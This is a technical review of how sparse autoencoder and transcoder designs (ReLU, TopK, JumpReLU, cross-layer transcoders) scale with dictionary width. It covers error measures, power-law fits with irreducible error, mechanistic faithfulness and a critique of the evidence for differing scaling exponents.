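# How ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders and transcoders scale with dictionary size

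## The dictionaries compared and how their error is measured

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite part of a language model's internal state as a short list of active units. These units, or latents, can number from a few thousand to tens of millions, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are active on any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's computation in terms a person can follow, use these dictionaries because many latents respond to something recognisable. For example, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes one latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that fires mostly on Polish surnames and another that fires on semicolons inside bracketed citations.

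The rewriting is never exact. Its error shrinks as the dictionary grows, roughly as a power law:

```
error = A × n^(−b)
```

Here n is the width, the total number of latents. On a log-log plot the formula gives a straight line. A sets the line's height, and b, the scaling exponent, sets its steepness. The practical question is whether dictionary designs differ only in A or also in b.

If two designs differ only in A, a constant offset, their lines are parallel, and the weaker design can match the better one's error with a fixed multiple of its latents. For example, if the weaker design's error is 25% higher at every width and b is 0.2, it needs about three times as many latents (1.25^5), whether the better design has ten thousand or ten million. If A is the same but the exponents are 0.20 and 0.25, the multiple grows with width. The weaker design then needs 100,000 latents to match 10,000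 of the better one, which is 10 times as many, and about 32 million to match one million, which is 32 times as many. Anyone who chooses a design from small runs and then trains a very large dictionary needs to know which case holds.

### What the dictionaries take apart

For each token, a transformer language model carries a vector of d numbers, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, with one hidden layer of "neurons") processes the token on its own. Both blocks add their output to what is already there:

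```
x_mid = x_in  + attention(x_in, earlier tokens)
x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

(The Pythia models, which turn up in several experiments, run the two blocks in parallel, so there the MLP reads x_in.)

A single neuron tends to fire in many unrelated contexts, which makes neurons poor units for an explanation. The usual account is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Dictionary learning assumes that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few directions from a much larger fixed set, and that training can find this set.

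### The common form and the activation functions

Nearly all the designs share one encoder and one decoder:

```
z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec
```

The dictionary reads x and produces ŷ, an approximation to some target y. Row i of W_enc is the direction that latent i detects. Column i of W_dec is the direction it writes, scaled by the activation z_i. Training minimises the squared error plus, in some designs, a penalty S on activations that are not sparse:

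```
‖y − ŷ‖² + λ S(z)
```

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the target is the input, y = x. The ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU versions differ in their activation function σ and penalty S.

The ReLU design sets negative values to zero and uses the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, as S. Ideally the penalty would be L0, the number of active latents, but that count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The L1 norm has a usable gradient, but it pulls every activation toward zero, an effect called activation shrinkage. It can also be lowered without making fewer latents active. Halving the encoder weights and biases and doubling the decoder weights halves the penalty and leaves the output unchanged. To prevent this, people who train these dictionaries either hold each decoder column at unit length or weight each activation by the length of its column.

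Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK function keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at k before training starts. The drawback is that an uninformative token gets as many latents as a difficult one.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the B × k largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens in their GPT-2 dictionary used one latent and others more than 80. Because the latents kept for one token depend on the other tokens in its batch, they switch to a single global threshold after training, the average of the smallest activation kept in each batch. The dictionary therefore behaves slightly differently in evaluation than in training, which can change its sparsity and error. Zhuo, Zhang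 and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tried a variant spanning all layers of a model, with one threshold per latent. Its average L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 at inference, and its error rose from 27.0% to 29.0% of the target's variance.

JumpReLU builds the threshold in from the start. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it as

```
JumpReLU_θ(u) = u if u > θ, otherwise 0
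```

with a separate learned θ for every latent, and they penalise L0 directly. The obstacle is again the missing gradient, because a tiny change in θ usually changes nothing for a given token. The expected loss over many tokens does vary smoothly with θ, however. They estimate its slope from the tokens whose values land in a narrow window around the threshold, a technique known as a straight-through estimator. Unlike k, the penalty weight λ does not fix L0 in advance, and hitting a chosen L0 usually takes several runs. Gated SAEs, a slightly older design, separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of how strongly. With shared encoder weights they are mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs, though their training loss differs.

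A threshold can remove noise without shrinking the genuine latents. Suppose four latents have values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 before the activation function, and the 0.3 is noise. ReLU keeps the first three. Lowering the biases by 0.5 removes the noise but reduces the two genuine latents to 1.5 and 0.4, which are too small. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps 2.0 and 0.9 unchanged, as does TopK with k = 2. TopK with k = 3 would also keep the noise.

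### What each design reads and what it must reconstruct

A transcoder keeps the encoder and decoder and changes the target. It reads the input of an MLP block and must predict the block's output. In the original version by Dunefsky and colleagues, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the loss is

```
‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁
```

so the transcoder is in effect a wider MLP with sparse activity that imitates the original one.

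Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, use TopK and add a linear shortcut from input to output, which makes a skip transcoder:

```
ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec
```

The matrix W_skip has d × d entries and applies to every input. It models the nearly linear part of the MLP, and the latents model the rest. Neither width nor L0 includes it, so a skip transcoder has more capacity than a plain one with the same n and k.

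To cover a whole model one can train a separate transcoder for every MLP block, a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a long methods paper from Anthropic, instead train all layers together as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). At each layer ℓ an encoder reads the residual stream, and the prediction for that layer's MLP output draws on the latents of that layer and of every earlier one:

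```
z^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)
ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ' ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} z^{ℓ'}
```

The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. For each latent, the penalty grows with the product of its activation and the combined length of its decoder vectors, then levels off. Deleting every decoder matrix with ℓ' < ℓ turns the CLT back into a set of PLTs.

| Design | Reads | Must reconstruct |
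|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | residual stream at one layer | the same vector |
| MLP-output SAE | output of one MLP | the same vector |
| Transcoder, skip transcoder | input of one MLP | output of that MLP |
| Per-layer transcoders | input of every MLP | output of each MLP, from its own layer's latents |
| Cross-layer transcoder | residual stream at every layer | output of each MLP, from latents at that layer and all earlier ones |

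Errors can be compared directly only between dictionaries with the same target, which is listed in the right-hand column. An MLP-output SAE and a transcoder on the same block share a target, and both Dunefsky and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues used that pairing to compare errors. A residual-stream SAE has a different target: the token's embedding plus the accumulated output of every block so far.

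Even when an SAE and a transcoder share a target, the transcoder's task is harder. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that an SAE receives the target as input and only has to encode it sparsely, while a transcoder must also learn the nonlinear function that produces the target. Without the sparsity limit, an SAE could reach zero error by copying its input, but a transcoder would still have to approximate the MLP.

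### Width, sparsity and normalized error

Papers on whole-model transcoders sometimes give width per layer and sometimes in total. Zhuo and colleagues report a latent size of 32,768 for their transcoders on the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base, which is per layer and comes to about 1.18 million overall. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer research model has 10 million latents in total. Transcoders of equal width can also differ in parameter count and compute. For L layers, a CLT has as many encoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of latents, but about L/2 times as many decoder parameters. Some latents may also never fire (dead latents), which makes the working dictionary narrower than its nominal width.

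L0 is similarly ambiguous. If ten latents are active at each of four layers, a set of PLTs uses ten latents for each MLP output. A CLT with the same activity can use ten latents for the first output and forty for the last, an average of 25 per output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore plots its comparison of transcoders twice, with raw L0 and with a count adjusted for these cross-layer writes.

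The standard measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, which other papers call normalized MSE or normalized loss:

```
FVU = mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² / mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²
```

The denominator is the error of always predicting the average target ȳ, so a perfect dictionary scores 0 and predicting ȳ scores 1. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that the score exceeds 1 when the reconstruction is worse than predicting ȳ.

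Normalizing removes the units but does not make errors on different targets comparable. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to W_skip converts a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder", since the MLP's output is added to the stream. The conversion adds the same x to the target and the prediction, so the squared error and the latents stay the same, and only the variance in the denominator changes. If the residual stream has ten times the variance of the MLP output, an FVU of 0.30 becomes 0.03. FVU therefore can't rank a residual-stream SAE that scores 0.05 against a transcoder that scores 0.20.

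A related distortion occurs within a single target when one direction carries most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the error along and across the dominant direction, which holds a share w of the variance:

```
FVU_total = w × FVU_along + (1 − w) × FVU_across
```

When w = 0.9 and the dominant direction is reconstructed almost perfectly, a total error of 0.03 means an error of 0.30 in everything else. The measured error also depends on which tokens are counted. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens whose activation norm exceeds twenty times the batch average, and nearly all of these are the first token of a sequence.

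Averaging over layers also hides large differences in error. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of a CLT the same ten latents, the overall FVU was 27.6%, but it ranged from under 4% in the last layer to over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

Some of these problems matter less when comparing slopes. Dividing every error by the same constant changes A but not the exponent b. The same is true of a dominant direction if every dictionary in the sweep captures it about equally well. If the narrow dictionaries fail to capture it and the wide ones succeed, the total error falls faster than the error in the remaining directions, and the fitted exponent is too steep for those directions. The exponent also depends on the target as well as the design, so different slopes for a residual-stream SAE and a transcoder could come from the data each has to fit.

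### Loss increase

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, whether or not the language model uses it. To account for this, researchers usually replace the original activation with the dictionary's output, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its next-token cross-entropy loss rises. Some papers instead report the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions.

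The increase in loss depends heavily on what was replaced. An MLP output is one of the terms added to the residual stream, whereas a residual-stream SAE replaces everything later layers receive about that token from earlier layers, except what attention brings in from other positions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* replaces every MLP in its four-layer model at once, which also lets errors compound from layer to layer.

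The choice of error measure also matters. Some earlier papers reported the share of loss "recovered" relative to setting the activation to zero. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure, but zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce an equally good language model. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

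Within one design, squared error and loss increase tend to move together. Gao and colleagues varied only the width at fixed L0 and found a clean power law between the two. The link is looser between designs, since their TopK dictionaries raised the loss less than the others did at equal squared error. The measures diverge most in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), who kept only the most active neurons of an MLP in Google's Gemma 3 4B and passed the pruned output through a trained linear map. This beat transcoders on KL divergence, though its FVU was substantially higher. They conclude that part of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. If that is right, one design's FVU could fall faster with dictionary size than another's without any improvement in loss, so anyone making a scaling claim has to name the measure.

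### Reading a reconstruction-sparsity curve

More active latents always make reconstruction easier, so an error value means little without its L0. The standard plot shows error against L0 for a fixed design and width as k or λ varies. The table below gives invented FVU values for two designs, P and Q, at two widths.

| L0 | P, 32,000 latents | Q, 32,000 latents | P, 128,000 latents | Q, 128,000 latents |
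|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

At 32,000 latents, Q needs 128 active latents to reach the 0.15 error that P reaches with 64. Each row holds L0 fixed, so comparing errors within a row shows how they scale with width. At L0 = 64, Q's error is a third higher than P's at both widths. Quadrupling the width multiplies both errors by 0.8, so both designs have an exponent of about 0.16. The gap is a constant factor, which Q can make up with roughly six times the width. If Q's error had fallen only to 0.18, its exponent would have been 0.08 and the gap would be growing.

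It is easy to compare errors from different rows by mistake. If Q's L0 drifts from 64 at the small width to 128 at the large one, its error appears to fall from 0.20 to 0.12, and the exponent comes out at 0.37, more than double the true figure. L0 drifted in this way when Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It rose with dictionary size under a constant penalty, so they had to increase the penalty for the larger runs. TopK avoids the problem because it sets L0 exactly. For designs that cannot, Gao and colleagues estimated the error at a common L0 by interpolating linearly between runs in log-log space.

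A lower reconstruction error does not always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct activations perfectly if its latents densely covered the whole space. Such a dictionary would store positions in that space without capturing any structure in the activations.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Papers in this literature use "faithful" in several senses, most of which concern substitution fidelity, or how well the model's activations and outputs are preserved when a dictionary replaces part of it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when its reconstruction error is small. Dunefsky and colleagues apply the word to both the squared-error term of their training loss and the loss increase. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) distinguishes "output faithfulness",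 how closely next-token predictions match, from "internal faithfulness", which it tests by comparing hidden states and by partially replacing layers. The distinction is useful because in one ablation the hidden states stayed close while the outputs under partial replacement got substantially worse. All of these tests check only whether the resulting values are correct.

Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property than substitution fidelity, because it requires the dictionary to reach the same values by the same steps as the original model. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a CLT, freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors, and add the reconstruction error back as a constant. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, so substitution fidelity on that prompt is perfect by design, but the mechanism could still be wrong. To test the mechanism,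 they perturb both models in the same way and compare the downstream changes. Their replacement and completeness scores do not test this; they measure how much of the traced influence runs through latents and how much through error terms. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead compare the Jacobian of a transcoder, the matrix of its responses to tiny input changes, with that of the MLP it imitates.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reach the right answer by a route the model does not use. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues show a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT collapses this path into latents at layer 1 that write directly to later layers, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if the real model does rebuild the signal layer by layer, the CLT's direct path is a shortcut that the model does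 not contain, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

Substitution fidelity does not establish the kind of fidelity that circuit analysis needs. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders and finds that the pictures keep their composition but lose fine detail. This is evidence of substitution fidelity, but the paper concludes from it that the dictionaries are faithful enough for circuit analysis.

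It is not obvious what mechanistic faithfulness would mean for a residual-stream SAE, because the SAE takes in a vector and returns nearly the same vector, and the original model has no step there for it to imitate. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point when they describe SAEs as decomposing representations rather than computations. Comparing FVU curves therefore can't show that transcoders are more mechanistically faithful than residual-stream SAEs, which would require an intervention that can be applied to both kinds of dictionary.

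## What theory says about offsets and exponents

Suppose two designs, P and Q, have the same target and the same L0, and each follows its own power law:

```
error_P = A_P × n^(−b_P)
error_Q = A_Q × n^(−b_Q)
```

Setting the errors equal and solving for Q's width gives the number of latents with which Q matches a P dictionary of width n_P:

```
n_Q = (A_Q / A_P)^(1/b_Q) × n_P^(b_P/b_Q)
```

If designs P and Q have equal exponents, Q needs (A_Q/A_P)^(1/b) times as many latents as P to match its performance. If P has the larger exponent, it eventually outperforms Q as width grows, so it hardly matters which design leads at small widths.

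### Converting error into latents

The exponents b are small, so a modest reduction in error has the same effect as a large increase in the number of latents. With b = 0.16, a 10% lower error at equal width has the same effect as using about 1.9 times as many latents (0.9^(−1/0.16)). With b = 0.10, the multiple is about 2.9. An estimate of how many latents one design saves over another therefore depends on the exponent as much as on the measured gap in error.

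A difference in exponents is hard to detect over a small range of dictionary sizes. Suppose two designs have the same error at 2^15 latents (about 33,000), and their errors fall with exponents of 0.16 and 0.12. At 2^17 latents their errors differ by only 6%, which could be mistaken for a small offset or noise. At 2^24 latents (about 17 million) they differ by about 28%, and the design with the smaller exponent needs 2^27 latents, 8 times as many, to match the other's error.

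### Irreducible error bends the line

A pure power law goes to zero as the dictionary widens. Many fits add a constant E for error that remains at any width:

```
error = A × n^(−b) + E
```

The slope on a log-log plot is then no longer b. Differentiating gives

```
local slope = b × A n^(−b) / (A n^(−b) + E)
```

which is b times the share of the error that extra width can still remove. The share shrinks as n grows, so the curve flattens, and a straight line through it has an exponent smaller than b.

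The effect can be large. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average L0 of 32 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, at four widths and three training lengths. Converting their best explained-variance scores to FVU gives:

| Latents | 128M tokens | 640M tokens | 1.28B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| 32k | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.319 |
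| 64k | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| 128k | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.280 |
| Exponent from first to last width | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the slope falls with each doubling, from 0.12 to 0.10 to 0.08. Koriagin and colleagues fit all their runs with a law that includes an irreducible FVU of 0.24 and get a width exponent of 0.486, almost five times the straight-line value. The two figures are consistent because the log-log slope at any width equals the exponent multiplied by the share of FVU above the irreducible part. In the middle of the range, FVU is about 0.31, so that share is 0.07/0.31, or about 22%, which gives a slope of about 0.11.

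The two fits give different predictions outside the measured range. At a million latents, the straight line predicts an FVU of 0.23, which is below the other fit's lower limit of 0.24 for any width. This doesn't establish 0.486 as the true exponent, because the widest dictionary was still improving when the token budget doubled from 640 million to 1.28 billion, so part of the bend may come from undertraining. In the bottom row of the table, the straight-line exponent doubles between the shortest and longest training runs, even though the design, data and widths stay the same.

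Two widths cannot distinguish a different exponent from a different irreducible error, since two points can't determine three unknowns. Suppose P's error falls from 0.200 to 0.160 between 2^15 and 2^17 latents, and Q's falls from 0.200 to 0.170. If P has no irreducible error, its exponent is 0.161 and its error at 2^24 will be 0.073. Q's two errors then allow at least these readings:

| Reading of Q | b | E | Error at 2^24 | Latents needed to match P at 2^24 |
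|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller exponent | 0.117 | 0 | 0.096 | about 10 times P's |
| Same exponent, irreducible error | 0.161 | 0.05 | 0.105 | about 200 times P's |

Adding a third width does little to separate the two readings. At 2^19 latents, the first predicts an error of 0.1445 and the second 0.1460. The difference of 0.0015 is about a third of the typical gap (0.0048) between the law of Koriagin and colleagues and the measurements it fits. Separating the readings requires many widths over a wide range, or very little noise.

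Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Geometric Wall* with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Most layers share only two widths, so they fit a power law without E at every layer. They call the result an "effective" exponent, and it underestimates b wherever E is not negligible. In Gemma 2 9B, they found that the curvature of the activation data alone accounts for 93% of the variation in this exponent across layers.

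However, curvature need not determine the true exponent. To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets in which the two varied independently. Each dataset was a manifold (a smooth surface, possibly of many dimensions) in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs on each at five widths from 256 to 4,096. Among manifolds of seven or more dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error left at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. They infer that curvature predicts the Gemma exponents mostly by raising the irreducible error. The exponent from a straight-line fit can therefore vary for reasons that have little to do with b.

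A large enough dictionary can reconstruct everything, so Gao and colleagues did not expect SAEs to have irreducible error, but including a term for it made their fits substantially better. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones have smaller exponents. When they trained TopK SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. At an exponent of 0.04, eight times the width lowers the error by only 8%, which is hard to distinguish from a constant. The irreducible term in a fit may therefore be a second power law that falls very slowly.

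### How the data can set the exponent

The formulas so far describe the scaling curves but don't explain them. The most explicit explanation for sparse dictionaries is a capacity-allocation model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). It is adapted from a model of neural networks in general in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024). Brill models a dataset as many clusters whose sizes follow a power law and asks how a network should divide a limited capacity among them. Michaud and colleagues replace the clusters with features of the activations and the capacity with latents.

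In their model an activation vector is a sum of features, and feature i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens. Each latent serves exactly one feature, and different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. The expected loss then separates into one term per feature:

```
loss = Σ p_i × L_i(n_i),   with Σ n_i = N
```

N is the total width, n_i is the number of latents that feature i receives, and L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on feature i when the feature is present. Training amounts to choosing the n_i that minimise the sum.

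The simplest features are discrete: each is either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent then captures a feature completely, and a second adds nothing. The best use of N latents is one for each of the N most common features. If frequencies fall with rank as

```
p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α))
```

then the features still missing have a total frequency proportional to N^(−α), and the reducible loss falls with exponent α. A wider dictionary improves only by adding rarer features, and the exponent describes how quickly features become rare.

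Other features have more than one dimension. A model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Assigning more latents to that circle, each covering a shorter arc, can keep reducing the dictionary's loss. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss was still falling slightly with dozens of latents. One reason is the penalty. Four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes can reconstruct any point on a unit circle exactly, but two of them are usually active and their activations sum to 1.27 on average, while a single latent pointing directly at the data needs an activation of only 1.

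Suppose now that the loss on each feature falls as n_i^(−β). At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, which gives

```
n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))
```

There are two regimes:

| | α < β | β < α |
|---|---|---|
| What extra latents mostly do | reach rarer features | tile common manifolds |
| Loss falls as | N^(−α) | N^(−β) |
| Features found grow as | N | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

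When β is large, adding latents to a common manifold soon brings little further gain, so the remaining latents go to new features. Extra latents keep bringing gains on common manifolds when β is small, and those manifolds take up most of the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase in latents gives only a fivefold increase in the number of features found. A single manifold can take up most of the dictionary. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α and all the others were discrete. With 100 million latents, the dictionary represented 3 million features.

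### Do real dictionaries tile?

The answer depends on α and β, and nobody has measured either well. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and for some spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When they also let the points vary in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, because the SAEs had learned a set of axes and stopped tiling. Features in real models also vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues regard this result as probably the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem.

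Their estimates of α are weaker. They rank the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each fires, and frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They suggest from this that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But the power in their own model is −(1+α), so −0.74 would make α negative. They seem to have left out the 1. They take a second estimate from the exponents of language-model scaling laws, 0.07 and 0.34, on the speculative assumption that features are the units of knowledge behind those laws.

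A more direct check is to look for latents with almost the same decoder direction, as neighbouring tiles on a low-dimensional manifold would have. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, only a small fraction of latents had a neighbour this close, and in the one SAE they inspected further, those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against heavy tiling of circles and other simple shapes, but weaker evidence against tiling of manifolds with six or eight dimensions, where even a thousand tiles would be fairly far apart.

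The model also assumes that features occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d of these, but under superposition it holds far more than d features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not orthogonal and make the assumption for convenience. The model is much more useful for showing what could change an exponent than for predicting its value.

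### What this implies for activation functions

The argument in this subsection is an inference from the model of Michaud and colleagues, who do not ask whether ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries should have different exponents.

If features are discrete, or if α < β for every design, the exponent is α. Because α is a property of the activations, a better activation function can only shift the offset. In the discrete case, the sparsity penalty also shifts only the offset, because each learned feature adds λ to the penalty and reduces the error by 1, which multiplies every gain by (1−λ).

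There is good evidence for the claim that data can change the exponent while the design stays fixed. Gao and colleagues used the same design on Gaussian noise and on GPT-2 activations and got exponents of 0.04 and 0.26, and in the synthetic experiment of Zaher and colleagues, the rate followed the dimension of the manifold. Neither experiment tests the other claim, that changing the design on fixed data leaves the exponent unchanged.

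It could fail in at least two ways. The first is through tiling. When β < α, the exponent is β, which depends on what a design gains from each additional tile. An L1 penalty rewards tiling because tiling makes activations smaller. TopK has no such penalty, but it limits each token to k latents, so representing a point on a manifold with one latent instead of two frees a slot for another feature. Because these incentives differ, β could differ too. Brill has a parallel result for neural networks, in which the learner can determine the regime even when the data are identical. The exponent on a cluster of dimension D is c/D, where c is at least 2 for a piecewise-constant approximation and at least 4 for a piecewise-linear one such as a ReLU network. In his main case D is 4 and α is 1, so the piecewise-constant learner scales with an exponent of about 0.5, while the piecewise-linear learner is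 at the boundary between the two regimes.

The available experiments give only hints about sparse dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs behaved alike on the artificial spheres, with slow gains on surfaces and early levelling off once strength varied, but they did not run TopK. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varies the number of active latents, k, on synthetic mixtures of known manifolds. It finds that a low k splits each manifold among unrelated groups of latents, while at an intermediate k a compact group spans it. If the way latents are allocated to manifolds changes with k, two designs compared at different sparsity could have different exponents for that reason alone.

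The second way is through irreducible error, which changes only the apparent exponent. Activation shrinkage is a likely source. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a ReLU SAE has a latent dedicated to it. Minimising (1−a)² + λa gives an activation of a = 1 − λ/2, which leaves a squared error of λ²/4 on every token where the feature appears. Widening the dictionary does not remove this error if λ stays the same. A TopK dictionary avoids it because it has no such penalty. The two designs could therefore have the same α, but a straight-line fit would give the ReLU design a smaller exponent. TopK also has irreducible error, because a token with more than k features present cannot have a separate latent active for each. This fits with the joint law of Gao and colleagues, in which the irreducible term shrinks as k grows.

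A finding that TopK is "steeper" than ReLU has at least two possible explanations, with different forecasts. If b differs, the gap widens by the same ratio with every doubling of width, but if only E differs, the weaker design eventually stops improving.

The same reasoning applies more loosely to transcoders. A transcoder approximates a function, which is closer to Brill's original setting than reconstruction is. Its exponent could differ from that of an SAE trained on the same MLP output because L_i depends partly on how hard the function is to approximate. A skip transcoder's linear shortcut might lower A, or it might remove a part of the target on which error falls only slowly as latents are added, in which case the fitted line would also become steeper.

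### Why a steeper curve is not in itself a better dictionary

The reason for caution is the degenerate limit that Gao and colleagues describe, in which an infinitely wide dictionary reconstructs perfectly with one active latent per token but captures no structure. No practical dictionary could approach this limit in the full activation space. If one latent has to approximate a vector in 768 dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/768), and halving it would take more than 10^115 latents. Far fewer latents are needed on a low-dimensional manifold. With one active latent per point, the error falls as n^(−2) on a circle and as n^(−1) on a two-dimensional surface, both much steeper than the language-model exponents above. Tiling such a manifold is a small-scale version of the degenerate limit. A dictionary that tiles can have lower error than one that uses the same latents for rare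 features, but it is less useful to a researcher looking for those features.

Gao and colleagues do not consider it fair to compare errors across widths, because a wider dictionary is a looser information bottleneck. Choosing which 32 latents are active conveys up to about 360 bits with 2^15 latents and up to about 650 bits with 2^24. Some of the fall in error along any scaling curve comes from this extra capacity, whether or not the additional latents mean anything.

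Low error also doesn't determine which latents should be active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can share a decoder, use at most k latents per input and satisfy the same bound on reconstruction error, yet assign different codes. Scores meant to measure interpretability can also fail to reveal this problem. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

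## Width sweeps that fit a scaling curve to autoencoders

The claim that autoencoder designs differ in scaling exponent, and not only by a constant factor, comes from one plot by Gao and colleagues. It shows normalized error against width for four activation functions, all at an L0 of 128. Gao and colleagues describe the TopK line as steeper than the ReLU line and conclude that the gap between the two designs grows with scale.

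### The sweep behind the claim

Besides ReLU and TopK, the plot includes Gated and ProLU SAEs. ProLU applies the same function as JumpReLU, but Gao and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty. The sweep does not test the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which penalise L0 directly, because they appeared a month later.

Gao and colleagues do not state which language model the plot describes, but it is probably GPT-4, even though the hyperparameters they list in detail are for GPT-2 small. The plot's errors run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which matches their GPT-4 dictionaries at this L0, whereas the errors of their GPT-2 small dictionaries run from about 0.06 to 0.3. If the plot does come from GPT-4, the evidence is somewhat weaker, because in a related comparison of the same four designs Gao and colleagues write that they are less confident in the GPT-4 runs than in the GPT-2 ones.

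The widths cover only about a factor of ten, from around ten thousand latents to around a hundred thousand. Gao and colleagues give no exponent for any of the four lines in the main text or appendices of the ICLR 2025 version of their paper. They compare slopes only for TopK and ReLU, and they say which line is steeper but not by how much. They rank Gated and ProLU only by error. At 32,768 latents, TopK has lower error than ReLU and ProLU and is comparable to Gated.

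Only the TopK points have an L0 of exactly 128. The other three lines are interpolated from a few runs at each width. On GPT-2 small, one version of ProLU could not be interpolated because all its runs ended with an L0 below 25.

Interpolation is risky because L0 can be much less stable than error. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Conerly and colleagues describe cases where they trained a ReLU dictionary with half as many latents for twice as long. Squared error and L1 changed by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%. A shift of that size can tilt a scaling curve:

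- In the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 (worked through below), 30% fewer active latents cost about 5% more error at 2^15 latents and an L0 near 128. A 5% bias at one end of a tenfold range of widths changes the exponent by 0.02.
- The trade-off can be much steeper for ReLU. Anthropic reports a residual-stream dictionary in a four-layer model whose error rises from 0.095 to 0.163 as L0 falls from 82 to 33. At that rate, 30% fewer active latents cost about 24% more error, and the same bias changes the exponent by 0.09.

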